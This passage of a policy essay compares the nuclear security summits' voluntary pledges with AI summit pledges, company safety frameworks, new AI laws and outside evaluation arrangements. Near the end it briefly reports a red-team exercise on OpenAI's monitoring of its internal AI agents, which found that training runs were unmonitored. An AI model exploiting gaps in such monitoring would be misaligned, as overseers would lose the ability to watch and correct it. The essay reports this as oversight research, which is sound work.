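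Martin Malin, a summit critic who worked with Nickolas Roth, agreed that the sixteen had identified a real gap. In the Belfer Center's *The gift of reminding everyone that disarmament still matters* (2016), he replied that securing hundreds of bombs' worth of civilian material could not wait for global disarmament. The sixteen were asking other countries to secure their stocks, but he pointed out that nine of them had never joined the 2014 initiative on implementing IAEA guidance and six had not ratified the amended physical protection treaty.

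Disarmament would also create security work, because someone has to move and store the material from dismantled warheads. Fitzpatrick and colleagues argue that accounting, peer reviews and joint exercises would help with this work and could give inspectors methods and baselines for verifying later cuts. Malin adds that states won't give up their arsenals while they fear an enemy's agents could steal a bomb or its ingredients overnight. These are good reasons to think security and disarmament can support each other, though a government could still improve its security without giving up any warheads.

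### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagree about how well armed forces guard their material, especially the bulk stocks outside warheads, compared with civilian operators. Results from mock attacks on both kinds of site would do much to settle this, but governments generally keep such results secret, so outsiders can't test the claim that military sites need no outside attention.

It is also unclear how much published information would help a thief. American officials released their HEU inventory in 2016, four years after the plutonium history, so they evidently did not think the earlier disclosure had done much harm. That is useful evidence for a country with thousands of warheads and well-known sites, but less so for Israel or Pakistan, where the size of the stock may itself be an important secret.

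No one knows how including military material would have affected the rest of the summits' work. Defenders of the exclusion think nuclear-armed states would have cooperated less. Brazil and its partners imply that other countries would have had more reason to cooperate, but Malin's list of measures those countries had not taken at home gives some reason to doubt this.

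## What happened after the summits ended

The last nuclear security summit was in April 2016. The years since are a rough test of how well the summits' commitments could last without further meetings. If critics of the voluntary pledges were right, countries should have done less to fulfill them once presidents stopped asking about them, and binding agreements should have held up better.

### The summit pledges at the IAEA

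Governments at the last summit anticipated the problem. They adopted action plans for five existing organisations and sent many of their joint pledges to the IAEA, which circulated them so that countries outside the summits could join.

Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, counts 11 of these circulars and calls most of them dormant. Only the one on insider threats (theft or sabotage by people who work at a site) had gained new countries in the previous five years. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026), an annual Japanese survey, likewise found the summit initiatives inactive in 2025, except those on insider threats. Neakrase (2025), in *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference*, a discussion paper by a senior director at NTI, sees slightly more activity. She lists the pledge on transport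 security as still active, and perhaps also the one on reducing civilian HEU, which Norway and the United States had recently tried to revive.

The 2014 Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation initiative had 38 members in 2016. According to Holgate, no country has joined since at least mid-2020. One of its four commitments was that security staff should be "demonstrably competent", an idea she writes "seems to have disappeared entirely" from discussions of nuclear security. This inactivity doesn't prove that members broke their promises, because they could still be following the IAEA's guidance without saying so.

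Countries that had not attended the summits showed little interest in the pledges from the start. Matchett reported in 2018 that only one of the three major circulars had attracted any country from outside the summits. The pledge most closely associated with the summits did worst with these countries, even though its sponsors had organised a recruitment drive. Officials who worked on it thought some governments hesitated because it came from the summits. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and now head of the IAEA, said in 2016 that diplomats in Vienna could not mention the summits without someone from an excluded country objecting. Norway deliberately kept its 2018 conference on HEU separate from the summits.

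This explanation differs from weak wording, because a stricter pledge from the same 53 countries would have caused at least as much resentment, and probably more. Matchett also thinks the organisers could easily have avoided much of the trouble. Holgate had estimated that only about ten more countries would have come if anyone could attend, and they could not have blocked gift baskets, which didn't need consensus. However, resentment among excluded countries doesn't explain why the countries that wrote the pledges also stopped talking about them.

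### Reviews, reports and removals

The IAEA's advisory missions lasted better, at least for a while. Holgate puts their number at five or six a year before the pandemic, compared with an average of about four during the summits. In 2024 there were only three. One year is a small sample, but the number of countries paying into the IAEA's nuclear security fund, which supports most of the agency's work in this area, was also shrinking.

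Some governments still invited reviewers. Pakistan, which never joined the 2014 initiative, announced that it would receive an IPPAS mission in 2026, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace. Its decision to accept a review after refusing to promise periodic ones supports the defenders' claim that the summits helped make outside review normal. It also suggests that the list of signatories is a poor guide to which governments will invite reviewers.

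Public reporting declined more clearly. During the summits, nearly all participants submitted progress reports. By 2023, only 24 of the 47 countries with major nuclear sites had published anything about their progress in the previous two years, according to NTI index data cited by Holgate. The two groups of countries are not the same, but the difference in reporting is large and fits the view that governments reported because other leaders were about to read the results.

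The action plans didn't keep up the momentum either. One was for the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a voluntary partnership that the United States and Russia founded in 2006 and led jointly. It had 89 member countries when it suspended its work in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The United States and Romania set up a successor, which had 63 members according to NTI (2026), but Russia, China and India were not among them. Another plan was for the Global Partnership against weapons of mass destruction, a donor group that has since shifted its focus to chemical and biological threats.

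The removals of material were the summits' most lasting result. A country that has shipped out its HEU and converted its reactor has no stock left to guard, even if its government loses interest in nuclear security. Holgate writes that the earlier work permanently reduced many risks, and that all new research reactors now run on low-enriched uranium, although no treaty requires it. But the remaining holders of civilian HEU seem unable or unwilling to give it up, and the remaining risks require continuing work. This suggests that voluntary pledges were much better at getting governments to take one-time actions than to sustain ongoing work.

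Governments also kept using the gift basket format after agreement at the wider meetings became harder. HSToday's *Countries Commit to Strengthening Nuclear Security Amid Concerns About Global Threats* reports that representatives of more than 140 countries adopted a declaration at an IAEA conference in February 2020. At the next such conference, in 2024, fewer ministers came and governments couldn't agree on a declaration, but groups of willing countries still issued two new joint statements, on nuclear energy and on advanced reactors. Defenders of the format had argued that it would let willing countries act without general agreement, as they did here, although it is too early to say whether the new statements will do better than the old ones.

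### What NTI's index measures

NTI's Nuclear Security Index scores countries from 0 to 100. In the 2023 edition, the median score of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material was 2.5 points lower than in 2020, the first fall since the index began. Eight countries had enlarged their stocks: Britain, France, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia. Eleven scored lower on "international assurances", the steps a country takes to give others confidence in its security. Only Belarus and Britain improved on that measure, both by hosting peer reviews.

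Countries in the Global South without weapons-usable material did better. Their median score rose by 3.5 points, according to NTI's *Build an Inclusive Narrative about the Importance of Nuclear Security*. Such gains help against sabotage and smuggling but do little to protect the largest stocks of bomb material.

In September 2026, NTI (2026) published a new edition, which reported a "dramatic deterioration" in Russia and the United States, the two countries that hold 79 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. Russia's score fell mainly because it had suspended international cooperation and produced more material. The American score fell further than any country's ever had between two editions, and the biggest cause was that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator, had lost much of its independence. But twelve countries improved steadily, and NTI hopes they will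 take over some of the leadership.

Because NTI's index relies on publicly available information, it can show whether a government has passed a rule, but not whether guards follow it. It records that 33 of the 50 countries with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require joint exercises between a site's guards and outside responders such as the police, but it can't measure whether the police arrive in time. Y-12 had many security rules in 2012, when its guards ignored the alarms. A country that guards its material well but publishes little may also score lower than it deserves.

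A country's score can also fall when nothing has changed at its sites, because the index takes account of political instability and of criminal or terrorist activity. These conditions had worsened in 12 of the 22 countries by 2023, compared with 5 in the previous edition. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not regulate the military and Department of Energy sites where most American bomb material is kept, so the decline in the American score is a warning about civilian regulation and future rules, not evidence that warhead plants have become more vulnerable to theft.

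The published rules did not start to deteriorate as soon as leaders stopped meeting. The median didn't fall in any edition up to 2020, four years after the last summit. NTI found that more countries introduced requirements for joint exercises in the late 2010s and early 2020s, but none has done so since 2023. New rules can take years to write, so some of these gains may have come from work that began during the summits.

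### The amended physical protection treaty

Countries kept joining the main binding agreement, the 2005 Amendment to the physical protection treaty, but more slowly. The amendment had 102 ratifications when it qualified to enter into force in 2016. By 2025 it had 138 parties, according to the IAEA. That is about four new parties a year, compared with about ten a year between 2010 and 2014. Some slowing was likely, because the countries that had not yet joined were less interested. Another 27 countries belong only to the original 1980 treaty.

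The parties held their first review conference in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022, a year late because of the pandemic and about a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Despite the difficult timing, they negotiated a long outcome document, and a majority of them asked the IAEA to hold another conference within six years. Neakrase considers the discussions substantive and the conference a success. The conference also served as a deadline for governments that had not yet ratified the Amendment. Brazil ratified it ten days before the conference opened, and twice as many countries ratified it in 2022 as in 2021, according to an earlier edition of the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's survey. Pakistan had similarly ratified it a week before the 2016 summit.

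The review did not involve checking what each party had done. Neakrase, who wants the treaty to be strong, argues that a review of implementation "should not be a formal reporting or assessment exercise". She would rather governments describe how they apply the treaty and what they find difficult. That may well be the most they would accept, but it means outsiders learn less about a country's security from a binding treaty than experts learn from carrying out a voluntary IPPAS mission.

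The second conference is due on 5–9 April 2027. Officials began preparing for the first in 2018, more than two years before its original date, and spent much of that time arguing about procedure and whether non-governmental organisations could attend. In the summer of 2025, less than two years before the second conference, Neakrase warned that the IAEA could not start preparing until the parties gave it instructions. Without instructions, she expected a single preparatory meeting in 2026, mostly about procedure.

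Herbach found in 2014 that very few parties met the treaty's duty to share their national laws, and Neakrase was still urging them to do so in 2025. She lists sending these laws to the IAEA among the major steps a government might announce at the next conference, which suggests how low expectations are for a duty that has bound some parties since 1987. Most countries publish their nuclear laws anyway, so the treaty's confidentiality clause, which protects sensitive information (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), is a weak excuse for not sharing them.

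Results for the other binding instruments have also been mixed over the decade. South Africa, often sceptical of new nuclear security measures, ratified the Amendment in 2024. The Security Council extended the mandate of the Resolution 1540 committee to 2032, but Holgate writes that disagreements among the Council's permanent members have hampered the committee's experts. In March 2022, Ukraine notified the other parties to the nuclear terrorism convention that it could not guarantee full implementation while it was under attack. None of these instruments provides a way to punish a government that breaks it.

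### The plutonium agreement

The Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement comes closest to a test of binding rules for military material. It committed Russia and the United States to each dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium that they had declared they no longer needed for defence. American officials estimated that the combined amount was enough for about 17,000 nuclear weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Terminates Plutonium Disposal Agreement With US* (2025).

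| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August–September 2000 | The two governments sign the agreement |
| September 2006 and April 2010 | They sign protocols to it, the second at the first summit |
| June 2011 | President Medvedev signs Russia's ratification law |
| October 2016 | President Putin suspends Russia's participation |
| May 2025 | The United States ends its programme to dilute and bury the plutonium |
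| October 2025 | Russia formally leaves the agreement |

Under the 2010 terms, both countries would mainly turn the plutonium into reactor fuel. Burning it in a reactor changes its composition and mixes it with highly radioactive waste. The United States later decided to dilute its plutonium with other material and bury it instead, a method called "dilute and dispose". Dilution makes the plutonium harder to recover but doesn't change its composition.

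The agreement required Russia's explicit approval for a change of method, but the United States went ahead without it. Pavel Podvig, writing on his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025), calls this one of the relatively rare cases in which the United States was at fault for violating an agreement. He thinks Russia didn't care much about the plutonium, but did care that Washington had disregarded a legal obligation.

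On 3 October 2016, Putin suspended the agreement by decree. Reif reports in *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* that the decree cited "unfriendly actions" by the United States and its "inability" to meet its obligations. Relations had already deteriorated badly over Ukraine, so the change of method was probably a real grievance as well as a convenient reason to suspend. A law signed later that month confirmed the suspension and set conditions for resuming cooperation, according to RFE/RL's *Putin Signs Law Suspending U.S.-Russian Plutonium Agreement*. Both chambers of the Russian parliament later approved a withdrawal, which Putin signed on 27 October 2025.

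The agreement may never have been legally in force. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Russia formally withdraws from the Protocol for the elimination of military plutonium* says it had been in force since July 2011. But the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) points out that Russia's ratification law was to take effect ten days after its official publication, and that Russia never published it. This makes the agreement a slightly worse test of binding law, though both governments acted for years as if it bound them.

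Putin's 2016 decree ordered that the plutonium covered by the agreement must not be used for weapons or any other military purpose, and the 2025 law did not revoke that promise. The decree is unilateral and Putin could cancel it at any time, but it has outlasted an agreement that took ten years to negotiate and revise. Podvig is confident that neither country will use the plutonium for weapons, though he attributes this to both having far more weapon-grade plutonium than they need, not to the decree.

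In May 2025, before Russia left the agreement, the United States ended the dilute-and-dispose programme that had caused the dispute and offered the surplus plutonium to industry, according to IPFM. If companies turn it into reactor fuel, that will be closer to the original plan than burying it. But the plutonium will first have to pass through commercial plants and transport routes, where thieves would have more opportunities to steal it than at a single store. Russia has fuelled its breeder reactors with civilian plutonium instead of the weapon-grade plutonium they were meant to burn under the agreement.

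France says it will use material from warheads it dismantled in the 1990s to build new ones if necessary. By contrast, a 1997 agreement between Russia and the United States bars about 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium from use in weapons and gives the United States a right to monitor it. IPFM believes the agreement was still in force at the start of 2025 but doubts that any American inspectors were visiting.

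### Weak pledges, lost attention or the break with Russia

The decline happened partly because the pledges were voluntary. A government that loses interest in a gift basket can stop acting on it, whereas Russia needed a decree, two laws and several parliamentary votes to leave the plutonium agreement. The Amendment continued to gain parties after nearly all the circulars had stopped, and it gave those parties a reason to meet in 2022. But the most active circular, on insider threats, is as voluntary as the dormant ones. Most parties to the Amendment also did not share their laws, and the United States did not keep to its agreed method of disposing of plutonium, even though these commitments were legally binding.

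Neakrase blames a loss of attention among senior officials, as climate change, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine took priority. The bursts of ratification before the 2016 summit and the 2022 conference support this explanation, since they show governments acting because a meeting was close. Lost attention can't explain everything, though. If it did, IPPAS missions would probably have declined soon after 2016, but they became more frequent until the pandemic.

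The break between Russia and the West explains much of what happened after 2022, including the end of the joint initiative on nuclear terrorism and some of the deadlock at the UN. It does not explain the fate of the 2014 initiative well, because Russia had never joined it. Cooperation between Washington and Moscow had collapsed by the end of 2014, yet 52 countries still held a productive summit without Russia in 2016.

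The other problem is declining American support. The United States had paid for much of the world's nuclear security work and persuaded other governments to take part, and Holgate writes that attempts to find new leaders and donors have had limited success. American budgets for international cooperation were already falling before the Trump administration cut them sharply in 2025. The treaty has also depended on American effort. For example, the joint request for a second review conference reached the IAEA through the American mission in Vienna. A convention like the one Brill and Bernhard proposed would have guaranteed regular meetings, which might have kept more governments interested. But it would not have replaced the American money, and Russia would probably not have joined.

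## Whether voluntary AI summit pledges face the same limit

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and these also rely on unenforceable pledges. Writers on AI governance often draw on nuclear history, but mostly on its treaties and agencies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys this literature, including many proposals that borrow from the IAEA, as well as from bodies for aviation, climate science and particle physics. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses the summits more directly. It describes how states use them as a "hook" for announcements and suggests that agreements made there could grow into standards like IAEA safeguards. Direct comparisons with the Nuclear Security Summits are hard to find, so the parallels between the two series are mostly inferred from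 their separate records.

### What the four AI summits produced

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the summit led to a scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test models.

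Four leading developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the British institute pre-release access by late April 2024, almost six months later.

The Seoul summit followed in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, and 27 nations undertook to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government. The summit's best-known result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to publish a "safety framework", a policy for managing severe risks, before the next summit.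 Unlike the pledges at the nuclear summits, which came from governments, these came from the firms that build the technology.

Their deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025, whose organisers had widened the agenda to include jobs, culture and public goods. The United States did not sign the summit's closing statement. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticised the meeting for turning to "boosterism" instead of continuing Bletchley's work on safety.

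The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has the widest support of these texts, with 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund on the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about two pages. Governments mostly "take note" of initiatives, such as a charter on access to AI and a playbook on workforce training. On safety, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Companies made separate pledges in New Delhi, including one to evaluate their models in more languages. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes that pledge as clear but nonbinding.

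### How much the texts require

Critics' complaints about the nuclear pledges concern legal duty, specific standards and outside checks. These complaints also apply to the AI texts, though to varying degrees. The last row of the table shows the 2014 nuclear security initiative for comparison.

| Text | Is it legally binding? | Does it contain a specific standard? | Does anyone outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|
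| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No | No | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | No | In part: a public framework by a fixed date, with thresholds that each company sets | Only if the company arranges it |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | No | No | No |
| Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation (2014) | No | In part: members "meet the intent" of IAEA guidance | Peer reviews "periodically", at the state's invitation |

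The Seoul commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are the most detailed. Each company agrees to assess the risks of its models and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It also agrees to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, monitor how close its models are to them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", it promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the risk below the threshold.

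However, each company makes the important judgements itself. A developer might decide, for example, that a model would be intolerable if it gave untrained people "substantial" help in making a biological weapon. It could then test a new model, find that it gives some help, conclude that the help is not substantial, and release it. Outsiders may disagree, but they would struggle to show that the developer had broken its word. The commitments require that it "should be possible" to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they don't require anyone outside the company to make that assessment. Companies need only explain how, "if at all", they involve outsiders.

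They may also withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk, as governments at the nuclear summits could withhold sensitive security information. They may change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

The Seoul text is firmer than the 2014 nuclear initiative on one point. The initiative set no dates for peer reviews, whereas anyone could check on 10 February 2025 whether an AI company had published a framework. But the initiative referred to detailed recommendations that governments had already negotiated at the IAEA. The AI companies had no such document to measure themselves against and wrote their own.

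### Empty promises, first steps or the wrong forum

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed the New Delhi declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises". According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, she told reporters that because the United States had refused to sign in Paris, its signature in New Delhi showed that the industry approved of the agenda. In January, before the summit, *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) had described how the original focus on safety weakened from one meeting to the next. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty International objected that voluntary pledges cannot replace regulation that people can enforce when AI violates their rights.

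Kak is right about the text of the New Delhi declaration, since it is hard to name anything a signatory could do that would violate it. Her inference from the American signature is weaker, because almost any government can sign a document with so little in it, whatever industry thinks. But Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, had said the day before, "We totally reject global governance of AI", so Washington evidently did not see the declaration as a step toward it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for much stricter rules, was less critical than Kak and called the commitments "not completely inconsequential".

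Kak's criticism applies less well to Seoul, where the companies promised something outsiders could look for. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue that the summits were a "forcing function", because companies expected to account for their promises at the next meeting. They add that the meetings gave the companies' safety teams more influence. The White House had claimed a similar "forcing effect" for the nuclear summits, and the same caution applies here. Henry de Zoete, one of the paper's main authors, was Britain's joint lead negotiator for the Seoul summit, and another contributor works on policy at Google DeepMind.

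Wildeford defends pledges as a first step more fully in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which he wrote from the Paris summit. He points out that airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and regulators later turned them into rules. He expects AI to follow a similar sequence, in which individual companies write policies, governments gather them into joint pledges, the practices that work become normal, and legislators impose them on companies that hold out. Trying a practice first also shows lawmakers whether it is workable. Courts might act even sooner. When judges decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do, so a precaution that most developers have adopted could become part of what the law counts as reasonable care.

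Some supporters of the Seoul commitments said at the time that these would not be enough. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Bengio said the commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, hoped they would lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

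Wildeford also warns that companies can withdraw from a pledge whenever they like, that a company that skips safety work may overtake a competitor that does it, and that AI may improve too quickly to follow the slow path that aviation took. The second risk suggests a difference from nuclear security. A country that guards its plutonium badly saves some money but gains no real advantage over its neighbours, whereas an AI company that shortens its tests may reach the market first, which gives its rivals a reason to shorten theirs. AI pledges could therefore weaken even while everyone is still paying attention to them.

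Others think these meetings shouldn't be expected to make rules. Just before the New Delhi summit, Leicht argued in *What AI Summits Are For* that the United States and China would govern the technology themselves and resist outside attempts to govern it. He thought summits could still help other countries plan for what is coming, and that useful results would be trade deals and national strategies, not treaties. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a comment from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues instead that large summits have too many participants and agendas to produce agreement, so smaller groups of experts or governments should work out solutions first and then bring them to the summits.

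That second proposal resembles the gift baskets of the nuclear summits. Few outside countries ever joined those, so the later stage may be the harder one. Leicht's argument fits the New Delhi summit but doesn't account for the Seoul summit, which produced something like a rule.

### Which companies kept their promises

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, graded all 16 original signatories when the Seoul deadline passed. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, summarises the result in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) as six companies fully meeting the commitments, four partly meeting them and six falling short. The grades themselves were harsher, with six companies getting an F and Anthropic getting the highest mark, a B- (The Midas Project, 2025). The group also found every company's risk thresholds vague, even though some companies had published everything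 they promised. The grades reflect one group's opinion of the policies' quality, but others can easily repeat the count of which companies had published.

Later counts of companies with a framework show little change. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports 12 in May 2025. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports "at least 12", more than half of which had announced their frameworks that year. By then the number of signatories had grown to 20. Eight of them, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

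Wildeford names Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 as having published frameworks around the Paris summit. The timing resembles the rush of treaty ratifications around the 2016 nuclear summit. In both cases the summit date seems to have prompted paperwork that might otherwise have taken much longer. The AI companies then stopped publishing frameworks almost as abruptly as they had started, and no later summit set a new deadline for those that had missed the first.

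The deadline didn't prompt every framework. OpenAI published its first one between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and some other companies might have done the same without a summit. But Bletchley may have had some influence, since in the months before it the British government had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies.

The companies promised to do more than publish a framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, covering how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and organises responsibility for them. The scores were low, which the researchers allow may be natural in such a young field, since they took their criteria partly from industries with decades of practice, such as nuclear power. More seriously, they found that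 the wording is often too vague for a reader to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Herbach had made much the same complaint about "meeting the intent" of IAEA guidance.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a panel of seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. This finding is harder to discount than the poor grades the reviewers gave, because readers can compare the old and new versions of a company's published policy. A sceptic might discount the grades because the institute campaigns for strict limits on AI and several of the reviewers share its concerns.

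The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why, so weaker thresholds don't necessarily break the pledge. Abandoning any commitment to stop would be much harder to reconcile with the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't control. As with the nuclear pledges, a one-time action proved easier than a continuing one. AI companies published a document on time more readily than they kept to its most demanding provision as their models improved.

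#### The White House pledges

The most detailed study of compliance concerns an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each of the 16 companies on what it had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its publications showed that it had done what the indicator described.

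| What was scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest company, OpenAI | 83% |
| Lowest company, Apple | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |
| Companies with 0% for protecting model weights | 11 of 16 |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's consent. Protecting them is the nearest equivalent in these pledges to guarding nuclear material. The 17 per cent average measures what companies disclosed, not how secure they were, a weakness it shares with NTI's nuclear index. Most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its defences. Some of the companies also build few models of their own, so the commitment hardly suited them.

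Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a way to monitor the companies' pledges, so two years later the public could not tell what most companies had done or whether the pledges had changed their behavior. They recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it. Governments submitted regular progress reports during the nuclear summits, so the nuclear pledges were better designed in this respect.

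The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, and early signatories also tended to score higher. Membership may encourage companies to keep their promises, but it is equally possible that the companies with the largest safety teams joined first, much as the countries most eager for the nuclear treaty ratified it first.

### From a Seoul promise to law

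The promise to publish a safety framework is a test of Wildeford's sequence, because legislators in two places have since adopted the idea. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly use frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable and include them in reporting requirements.

In Europe, the AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including assessing and reducing severe risks. A Code of Practice completed in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office. Velasco and colleagues, writing in January 2025 when the Code was still a draft, credit the summit commitments with providing a platform for it. This is plausible, since the drafters could build on what many of the companies had already agreed to do.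 But EU governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies signed in Seoul, so the commitments may have shaped how companies meet the Act's duties but can't have created them.

California went further in September 2025 with a law called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers of the most advanced models must write, publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk and how they use outside assessors. They must publish any significant change to the framework, with their reasons, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

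Nearly all of these elements also appear in the Seoul commitments. California's legislators may have taken them from there, or they may have copied the policies of companies based in the state, some of which were older than the Seoul text. Either way, within 20 months of the summit, a practice that companies had promised voluntarily became a legal duty for some of the largest of them.

The nuclear summits helped to recruit parties to an existing treaty, the 2005 Amendment, which took almost eleven years to enter into force. The AI pledges may have supplied some of the content of new laws, and in much less time. The pace was faster because a legislature can bind a company that objects, while a state joins a treaty only if it chooses to. This is probably the most important difference between the two series of summits, and it makes voluntariness a less permanent limit on companies' pledges than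 on governments'.

Governments' pledges at the AI summits have no such route into law. At Seoul, ministers agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, which would have given companies an outside standard to meet. The New Delhi declaration, issued less than two years later, does not mention them. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research group, observes in its commentary *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) that the New Delhi summit created no means of enforcement either, and hopes that a new UN dialogue on AI will provide measurable indicators.

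The new laws also leave much to the companies. Under SB 53, a developer sets its own thresholds and may weaken them if it publishes the change. The law can punish a company that ignores its framework, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the retreat that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described. The amended nuclear treaty similarly leaves the level of protection to each state. In both fields, legislators found it easier to require a system for managing risk than to say how much risk is acceptable.

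Law does not always last longer than a pledge. Wang and colleagues note that the American government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which contained mandatory requirements, but never undid the White House commitments. In those commitments, the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

### Who invites the evaluators and who can publish

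Even a legal duty to follow a framework means little if nobody outside the company can tell whether the company is following it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* argues that an independent organisation should check this, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews by May 2025. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and placed outside evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The table compares these two arrangements with the IAEA's IPPAS missions.

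| | IPPAS mission | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who invites the reviewers? | The state | The company | The company |
| Who are they? | An IAEA team, whose members the host can reject | Six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What can they see? | Laws, regulations and at least one site the host selects | Much of what an employee can see | What the agreed scope allows |
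| Who can withhold findings? | The state, which receives a confidential report | The company, through narrow redactions but no veto | The company, which can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Who can publish? | The state, if it wishes | METR | The evaluators |

All three kinds of review require an invitation, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed that their reviewers will publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, so its arrangement with METR is not yet its normal practice.

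Redactions can still remove much of the evidence. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore had to take much of the reasoning on trust, but they could see METR's conclusions. It judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it thought the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

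Publication also makes it easier to see whether a company responds. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR described tests that its researchers and others from Redwood Research ran on how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. They found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models train by trial and error. OpenAI reported that it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. Outsiders can read the original finding, which they usually can't do with IPPAS reports, but they still rely on OpenAI's word that it has fixed the problem.

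IPPAS missions have one advantage over AI evaluations: the IAEA is an intergovernmental body that has reviewed dozens of countries under common guidance. AI companies each choose from a handful of private evaluators and negotiate their own terms, and the evaluators have no common standard to apply. Participants in discussions described by Brookings (2026) generally agreed that AI needs a wider system of independent evaluation, but saw structural and timing obstacles to getting the necessary data.

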